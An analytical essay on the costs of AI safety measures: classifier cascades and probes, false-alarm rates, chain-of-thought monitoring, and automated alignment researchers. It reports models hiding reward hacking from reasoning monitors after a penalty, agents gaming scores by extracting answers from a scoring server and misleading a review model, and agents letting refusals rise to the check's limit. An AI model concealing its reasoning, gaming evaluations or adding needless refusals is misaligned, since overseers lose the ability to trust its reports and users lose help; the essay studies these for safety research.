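Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used one classifier to check all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second, which needed about three times as much compute. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times what the second classifier would have used to check everything. The first classifier accounted for 77% of that, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

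The researchers replaced it with a linear probe. As the main model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and sums the results to get a score. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

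The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier. With $c_1$ close to zero, the average compute per request is about 0.055 times what the second-stage classifier uses. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. For requests that reach the second stage, the system averages the two scores because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

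The table compares the successive systems. The last column counts serious weaknesses that hired testers found.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
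| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The last system uses the least computing and appears to be the hardest to defeat, although testers found only one serious weakness in it, so its measured rate of weaknesses is imprecise. It refuses 140 more requests per million than the cascade before it, a small increase for an eightfold saving in computing.

Better engineering also contributed. Moving from the single classifier to the cascade cut compute use by a factor of 5.4, but a newer, more efficient version of the more compute-intensive classifier would have cut it by a factor of 3 without the cascade.

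Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a larger drop than the table shows. The 0.38% figure comes from a different set of rules and a small sample. The table compares like with like, and there refusals fell by about a third.

The fall in computing cost is more trustworthy. Anthropic puts the new overhead at about 1%, which roughly matches 3.5% of the original 23.7%, or 0.8%. But the 1% is measured against the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model, so the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one.

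Testing these systems also costs money. Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers $95,000 in rewards, and the final system of 2026 went through about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks. These costs are small for a leading developer, but it has to repeat some of the testing whenever the classifiers change.

### The cost of one million requests

Suppose a company receives a million requests, nearly all of them harmless, and each takes the same amount of computing to answer. Anthropic's published rates for the two generations give these costs:

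| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Equivalent number of extra requests | 237,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Answers lost | 3,800 | 500 |

If the company can't get more chips, it has to serve fewer customers. The computing power needed to answer a million unscreened requests would be enough for about 808,000 with the first generation (1,000,000 ÷ 1.237) and about 990,000 with the second.

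False refusals are a small share of the total, but they mostly affect a few users. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests are about chemistry and that every false refusal is among them. The first generation would then refuse 38% of harmless chemistry requests, and the second 5%. Real refusals are less concentrated, but Sharma and colleagues did find a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist might be refused often enough to switch to a competitor, while someone who uses a chatbot to write emails would almost never be refused.

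### Why most alarms are false

Very few people ask a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon. Suppose 10 of the million requests are real attempts. The second-generation system refuses about 500 requests, so even if it catches all 10 attempts, 490 of its 500 alarms, or 98%, are false. For the first-generation system, with 3,800 alarms, 99.7% would be false.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful requests that the system catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

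$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 10 in a million, $s$ at 95% and $f$ at 0.05%, only 1.9% of alarms are correct. Half would be correct if about one request in 1,900 were harmful, or if the company lowered its false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000, 50 times lower than the rate Anthropic achieved.

This limits what a company can sensibly do with an alarm. Closing the account of everyone who triggered one would punish about 49 innocent users for each guilty one. Employees who spent five minutes on each of the 500 flagged requests would need about 42 hours to find the ten real attempts. Stopping one answer is a much milder response, and a user with a harmless question can often ask it again in other words.

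A cascade is useful here because false alarms at the first check do little harm. Out of a million requests, the probe passes about 55,000 to the second stage, which clears about 54,500 of them. Almost all of the probe's alarms are false, but each uses a little extra computing instead of blocking an answer.

Whether stopping ten attempts justifies losing 490 answers depends on how much damage those attempts could do and on what the filtered model is compared with. Sharma and colleagues wanted their safeguards to allow the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities. If the alternative is to withhold such a model, the classifiers have a negative tax, because they let the company sell something it otherwise couldn't. Compared with a careless rival that releases the same model without a filter, the tax is about 1% in computing and 1 lost answer in 2,000, which few customers would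 change supplier over.

Monitoring an agent is harder than spotting a forbidden subject, and so far it adds more overhead. OpenAI's 20% overhead for monitoring its internal models is much closer to that of Anthropic's first generation than its second. OpenAI already uses lightweight detectors followed by more powerful investigators, so it can't expect the same saving from adding a cascade, though more efficient investigators would reduce the overhead.

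### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers have another model read an agent's written reasoning, or chain of thought, because an agent planning to cheat often writes down the plan there. This can catch behaviour that a filter for weapons questions would miss, such as falsifying a log or cheating on a programming task.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for AI safety, explains why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Standard models can't reason at length without writing it down, so a harmful act that takes complicated planning should leave traces in the text. The method misses harms that need no such planning, and very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. The Forum therefore recommends it as one of several safeguards.

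Developers got readable reasoning without extra effort, as a by-product of training models to solve harder problems. Keeping it has a downside when a developer could make a model better or cheaper by making its reasoning less informative. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by refusing to do so.

The tax can be a less polished model or extra compute. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that developers may have to refrain from optimising the chain of thought directly, even if the resulting model is less polished. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described a choice between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that can match its capability by reasoning for longer. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but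 the model uses more compute in total.

Suppose a large model costs 4 units per token and solves a problem in 500 tokens, while a smaller one costs 1 unit per token and needs 3,000. Each solution then costs 2,000 units with the large model and 3,000 with the smaller one, so the developer pays 50% more to use the smaller model, whose reasoning it can check. The monitor also has six times as much text to read. These costs recur with every problem, and customers may have to wait longer for answers.

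Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested how much information is lost when a developer instead trains a model to reason briefly. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Another language model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it included every step needed to reach the answer and whether a person could understand it. The combined score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The average loss is modest, but the missing steps matter most for monitoring in the rare cases where something has gone wrong.

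The researchers then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative. For each question, the model made $n$ attempts, each with its own reasoning and answer. Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives the answer from attempt $i$ after the reasoning from attempt $k$. Apart from an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward for attempt $i$ was

$$\log \frac{P_{ii}}{(P_{i1} + P_{i2} + \cdots + P_{in})/n}$$

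The numerator is the probability of the answer after the reasoning from the same attempt. The denominator is its average probability after the reasoning from each of the $n$ attempts. If the answer has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 30% on average, the reward is about 1.1. If both are 90%, the reward is zero, because the answer is no more likely after its own reasoning than it is on average. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which answers a given piece of reasoning leads to, so that it doesn't develop a private code.

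On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. A developer can therefore keep much of the saving from shorter reasoning without losing all the information that shortening would otherwise remove, but it still has to trade one against the other and run an extra stage of training.

### Google's accidental penalty

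Training meant to improve a model's behaviour can also damage its chain of thought. During reinforcement learning, models often find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer that sees a model writing about a shortcut might naturally penalise the model for writing about it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

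Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, gives further details. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared in the model's reasoning. Over the same period, signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was getting worse.

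If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model could still have used far fewer hacking-related words if it mentioned each shortcut more briefly.

The increase in shortcuts may have had nothing to do with the penalty, since models often get better at finding them during reinforcement learning. The penalty is a more likely cause of the model's silence about them, because in a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model's discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is one small run that nobody designed as an experiment, but the result agrees with that of Baker and colleagues, who deliberately penalised a model for writing about cheating and found that it learned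 to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

A developer that forgoes such penalties gives up a quick way to make the reasoning look better. It has to find and correct the tasks that reward cheating, which takes researchers' time, and it may have to hide some ugly reasoning from customers. In return, it can still see most of what goes wrong. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have missed 11% of all shortcuts at the start of Google's run and 36% at the end. Since the penalty didn't reduce the number of shortcuts, Google would have lost that information and gained nothing. On this evidence, leaving the reasoning alone is one of the more worthwhile AI safety measures for the effort it takes.

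Further training can partly repair the damage. Anwar and colleagues took a small coding model that had learned to conceal its cheating, so that a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4% of cases. After they trained the model, the monitor caught 37.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing more raised the detection rate to only 3.9%, so length alone does not make reasoning informative.

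### Models that reason without writing

Developers give up more by avoiding a technique that hides some of a model's thinking when that technique also improves the model. In September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. Recurrent depth lets a model pass its internal activations through some of its layers several times before it writes anything. This improved Astra's performance, but it also made less of the model's thinking visible.

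Astra's use of the technique is reportedly limited. According to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), safety researchers are more worried about how it will be used next. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, fears that developers will scale the technique up until models do almost all their reasoning internally. Such models would no longer have to write down long reasoning, and the Frontier Model Forum's case for monitoring depends on models having to do so.

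OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is "a core goal of our current research program". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asked developers to report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. The paper also called for research into which architectures and kinds of training make reasoning harder to monitor.

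OpenAI has since done some of that research, and the results suggest that the monitorability tax will rise. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make monitoring less useful: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning looks like. Models that predict text better after pretraining, and models with certain changes to their architecture, tend to be better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that these are imperfect measures, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

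If so, a developer that wants to keep reading its models' reasoning will have to give up more and more. It could easily avoid recurrent depth, but it can hardly avoid better pretraining. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested that laws may be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom", because a company that gives up such techniques on its own falls behind rivals that use them.

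## Automated researchers that fix alignment failures

Researchers' time makes up much of what Leike calls the development tax. If AI agents could do alignment research for a few dollars an hour, a careful developer could afford far more of it, and the agents might also find methods that reduce a model's performance less. Anthropic tried this twice in 2026 with Claude models it calls automated alignment researchers, which propose ideas, write code, run experiments and share their findings.

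### Learning from a weaker teacher

The April experiment addressed a problem that developers will face if models become much more capable than the people who train them. People could then give only unreliable feedback, and a model trained on it might end up no better than the feedback. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues replaced the people with a weak teacher model of half a billion parameters, which trained a student model of four billion. The student's main task was to learn from the teacher's imperfect labels to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

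The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the student's score after learning from the teacher, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's score, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. The missing quarter of the gap resembles the tax Christiano described, because the student has this ability but its supervisor can't bring it out.

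Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the computing for their experiments.

The agents did best with a little guidance. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals. Without these, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas but still achieved almost three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow also hurt performance, because agents without one ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

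The comparison with people is uneven. Two people worked for seven days, perhaps 110 hours in total, and they tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test.

Results on other tasks were uneven. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human result. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's guesses from before training, which were much poorer for code.

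Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, but on Sonnet 4 the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of reading the large model's preferences was too crude. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' ideas are useless for commercial models, but it was the experiment's only test on such a model, so the 0.97 is little evidence of what the alignment tax would be for a leading developer.

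### Ten failures and one score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical task. The agents had to find a way to train each of ten common failures out of a small open model already trained to follow instructions. The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect safety score the best method closed.

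| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
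| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey that other Claude models had compiled. An agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted the score for all five agents to see.

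The score combines three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the share of the gap closed is

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

where 1 is a perfect score. The overall score is the geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%, and it would be zero if the third benchmark hadn't improved at all. An agent therefore can't get a good score by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

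When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't worked on, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

The main methods generalised better. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst resulting behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untreated ones in almost every comparison.

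The audits sometimes showed much smaller gains than the benchmarks. In three-turn conversations, the best method for reducing deception lowered the average audit rating from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the distance to the safest rating of 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The method for resisting prompt injection did well on both, and lowered its audit rating from 8.7 to 2.1.

### The ability the fixes cost

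Every method also had to pass a capability check of 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). For each test, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ability reasonably consistent with the score. A method failed only if the trained model's interval was entirely below the original model's.

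That rule is lenient. Suppose the original model gets 80% of 200 questions right, which gives an interval of about 74% to 86%. If training lowers the score to 70%, the new interval is about 64% to 76%. The intervals overlap, so the method passes, even though the drop would be significant on a standard test of the difference between two such scores. A score of 66% would fail. In the actual experiment, a method failed the check only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

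An appendix reports the accepted changes in benchmark scores. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten best methods, and GSM8K scores for seven. The method targeting reward hacking, the agents' greatest success by safety score, lost 10 points on GSM8K, and the one targeting social bias lost 5. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for those targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination.

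Any one of these falls could be partly chance, but chance alone would have produced some rises too. The ten runs used only five starting models, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Even so, the fixes most likely made the models worse at following instructions. The losses are large compared with those in earlier work. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score by only 7 points.

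To protect general ability, 63% of the agents' methods either penalised drift from the original model or mixed in ordinary instruction data, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. The best method for reducing deception also included examples in which the model obeys harmless formatting requests, because the agent that designed it had noticed that a model trained to ignore pressure might learn to ignore every instruction added to a question. The agent wrote in its paper that it expected the result to generalise "without a capability tax", but deception is among the five failures with the largest losses in instruction following.

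The largest losses fall just short of what the check could detect, which may not be a coincidence. The agents got credit for safety but none for ability above the minimum, so a search through 150 methods would tend to sacrifice whatever ability the check didn't protect. A stricter check might have produced methods with a lower alignment tax, but perhaps also smaller safety gains. Halving the smallest detectable drop takes about four times as many questions, but this is manageable because a developer could reserve the longer test for the few best methods.

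The check would also miss some problems even if it had more questions. Its MMLU part compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, so it can't detect whether the model has started to hedge or refuse in conversation. None of the three tests covers programming or long tasks with tools.

### Safety gains that came from refusing

Chen and colleagues ran two larger experiments that did check for excessive refusal. In each, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a bigger open model. The score was the geometric mean of the percentages by which the gaps shrank, counting only behaviours that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten that improved. A score of 20 could mean that all ten gaps shrank by about a fifth. The researchers rejected any version that was measurably more likely than the original to refuse harmless requests.

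| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Versions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Versions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for excessive refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best score among accepted versions | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among rejected versions | 48.0 | 54.4 |

For the smaller model, allowing more refusals would have more than doubled the safety score. The rejected version closed 58% of the gap on self-harm, compared with 13% for the accepted one, and did better on nine of the ten behaviours. Its average rating for excessive refusal was 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 1.01 for the original model. That average could mean, for example, that the model was clearly overcautious (a rating of 5) in about 22% of conversations and not at all in the rest, which many customers would notice.

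The tradeoff was even worse for the larger model. Its four highest-scoring versions had also become measurably worse at school mathematics. The highest-scoring version rejected only for excessive refusal scored 42.8, not far above the accepted version's 38.7.

Because the developer in these experiments holds helpfulness fixed, the alignment tax takes the form of forgone safety instead of lost usefulness. The ten behaviours hardly conflicted with one another, since most of the best versions improved all of them, but they did conflict with willingness to help. Both winning versions only just passed the refusal check, which again suggests that the agents let refusals rise as far as the check allowed. A better method might avoid this conflict, but the agents' last 41 attempts in the smaller model's run and last 112 in the larger model's run all failed to beat that run's winner.

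### Comparing the agents with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the researchers then carried out. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human method.

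Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130, plus the cost of chip time. A person paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. This is a large saving on researchers' time, which is part of Leike's development tax, though the comparison leaves out the cost of the people who designed the experiment.

The comparison exaggerates the agents' ability as researchers, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. For reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. The scoring rules give a proposal zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark or fails the capability check. An agent whose proposal scored zero would see the result and try something else.

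The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value by luck alone. The tests on unseen benchmarks show that the result isn't all luck, but the percentages in the first table are probably somewhat too high.

Anthropic's announcement makes the difference look larger by reporting that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. The agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human one, and both had the same central idea, which was to train the model towards its own honest answers. The advantage was bigger for jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed about 10%.

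Another test compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were similar, so experienced people may add little to proposing methods, at least when a benchmark can quickly sort good proposals from bad ones.

### Cheating

Agents in both experiments tried to raise their scores without doing the work. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. Others ran programs to see whether they worked, though the task was to judge them from the teacher's labels. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, but they had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some,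 the agents found others.

In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in 8, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category. The monitor detected no cheating in the ten winning methods.

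These numbers cover only what the monitor caught, and the monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its written reasoning. A developer that gives up readable reasoning for a better model may therefore have to spend more on checking its automated researchers.

### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

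In the most relevant test for self-improving AI, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before that version had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

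The result does not show that a few thousand examples could replace most of a company's alignment training, which would greatly reduce the development tax. Sonnet optimised directly for the audit that produced both figures, while Anthropic's own training has to cover many behaviours that the audit doesn't measure. The early version had already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not apply directly to alignment as a whole.

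They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, given how easily later training weakened safety in Springer and colleagues' experiments. The agents are cheap enough to rerun after each round of training, but each rerun could lower instruction following again.

The researchers have since narrowed their claims. The first version of the paper was called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as "preserving general capability". The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that existing benchmarks measure. The abstract now reads "largely preserving", which is more accurate given the losses on IFEval.

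### Evaluation as the bottleneck

In both experiments, an agent could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Anthropic chose the April problem partly for this reason, and warns that most alignment problems are much less tidy. It suggests that if agents can produce ideas easily, the main difficulty in alignment research could become evaluation, which means designing tests that people can trust.

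The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had examined this difficulty a year earlier in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He starts from the worry that AI may greatly accelerate capabilities research while safety work still depends on slow and scarce people. As an intermediate goal, he proposes an "alignment MVP" (after the business term "minimum viable product"), an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one can be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and that it would make the rest of the work much faster.

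Evaluation is central to that goal because developers improve a system by telling its good work from its bad work. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is harder for some types of research than others. Tasks where the aim is to raise a numerical score are the easiest to evaluate. Empirical alignment research is harder, but it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, is the hardest, because people can often check it only by thinking about it, and experts disagree about which existing work is good.

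People can judge research by its content or by how it was produced. A scientist who can't check every step of a colleague's paper may still trust it because they believe the colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith points out that evidence of honest effort is harder to get for an AI system, which might be telling its evaluators what they want to hear. The problem is much worse if the system is scheming (secretly pursuing power), because it could then sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas.

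Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. Companies need to evaluate AI work in many other fields, so they will invest in doing it well. Automated empirical researchers could also improve the methods for checking conceptual work, for example by testing techniques that detect deception. Developers could therefore automate the easier research first and use it to make the harder research safer to automate. Because this plan needs time and computing power, Carlsmith thinks restraint in developing capabilities remains extremely important.

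Anthropic's experiments support the first step of the plan, since agents made real progress when the goal was to raise a measurable score. They also show that evaluation can fail even on such tasks, because agents found unforeseen ways to cheat and a check meant to protect general ability allowed losses of 10 points or more. Mistakes like these are easier to find in a benchmark score than in an argument about whether a new system is safe.

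Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic about the later steps. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely test a very powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how relevant it is. There are no clear criteria for that judgement, and people may repeat the same errors without noticing. Developers could then release a misaligned system in good faith, even after paying for a great deal of safety research.

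The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues against waiting for AI to solve the problem. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post that deliberately omits caveats, begins with the claims that "AI safety will not be solved on its own" and that an AI scientist can't solve it alone. Barak favours practical safety measures at every stage of development over a theoretical breakthrough. A later post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), reports that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

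The experiments give Barak's position some support, because the agents worked only after people had chosen the failures, checked the benchmarks by hand and written the rules against cheating. A developer that puts off this work until its agents are better at research will have nothing reliable for them to optimise. But the Sonnet result suggests that once good tests exist, agents can do much of the remaining work in days.

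Automation therefore reduces the effort of trying alignment methods much more than the effort of checking whether they work. Checking remains part of the alignment tax because a careless developer can skip it or accept whatever its agents report. Some evaluation is also inherently slow. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

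## Cotton-Barratt's forecast of when safety costs most

If AI agents speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, a developer must spend a larger share of its money on alignment to stay safe. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes how that share could change as a dangerous technology becomes more powerful. A second post applies the model to AI and forecasts when the share will be highest.

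### Required safety at each level of capability

In the model, $C$ is how capable the technology is, and $S(C)$ is how much safety it needs at that level to avert disaster. Cotton-Barratt measures both by the total investment needed to reach them, in dollars or months of researchers' time. With both in the same units, one can be divided by the other to give the required safety spending ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

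At a ratio of 10%, a developer has to have spent 10 cents on safety for every dollar it has spent on capabilities.

This ratio is separate from performance loss. Safety work can be expensive without lowering a model's scores, whereas Huang and colleagues' training on one-sentence refusals was cheap and lowered them a lot.

Cotton-Barratt wanted to reconcile two ways of talking about AI safety. Some people speak of solving alignment, after which spending on it could stop, while others speak of paying a tax forever. Some problems have lasting solutions. For example, engineers can reuse fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings. Other problems, such as computer security, need continuing work because each new kind of software gives attackers new openings. $S$ stops rising once someone finds a lasting solution, but it keeps rising with $C$ if the problem needs continuing work.

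Most real problems combine the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but every message that uses one is slightly longer. Cotton-Barratt draws curves and gives no formula, but a simple one for the mixed case is

$$S(C) = F + rC, \qquad \frac{S(C)}{C} = \frac{F}{C} + r$$

where $F$ is the one-time cost of the research and $r$ is the continuing cost per dollar of capability. As $C$ grows, $F$ matters less and less, and the ratio falls towards $r$.

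The next table uses invented figures in billions of dollars. The last three rows follow the formula, with $F = 45$ and $r = 5\%$. In the first two rows, the technology is still too weak to need most of that research.

| Stage | $C$ | $S$ | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Somewhat dangerous | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Very dangerous, research unfinished | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Very dangerous, research finished | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |
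| Mature | 10,000 | 545 | 5.5% |

The ratio rises to 50% and then falls, although total safety spending never falls. Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies that are dangerous to have such a peak. A technology with little power needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions, but in between someone also has to pay for the safety research. There could be several peaks, or none if researchers finish the safety work before they learn to build the technology efficiently.

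He thinks whether developers can coordinate to pay depends most on the height of the peak. A ratio that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to sustain, while spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also harder to handle than a gradual one. If a breakthrough took the technology in the table straight from the second row to the third, its developer would need another $49 billion of safety work before it could safely continue. A short peak is easier to sustain than a long one because people may accept a large one-off expense. The long-run level matters because competition eventually has time to reduce any voluntary spending.

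Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, each showing the spending needed to keep risk within a given tolerance. The $50 billion in the table might hold the risk of catastrophe to 10%, while reducing it to 1% might require $60 billion or $600 billion. When engineers understand a problem well, extra safety mostly means more backups, and the contours lie close together. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. In that case, a developer that pays a 50% alignment tax may have no idea how much risk remains.

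Measuring everything by investment hides the importance of time. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some safety work may be possible only after AI reaches a certain level of capability, and that people may need time to think it through. A company with $49 billion could therefore be unable to spend it usefully in three months.

### How automation changes the ratio

In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that AI differs from technologies such as solar panels because AI systems will eventually do most of the research on both capabilities and safety, whereas better solar panels do very little to help solar panel research. The required ratio then depends on which kind of research AI systems automate first.

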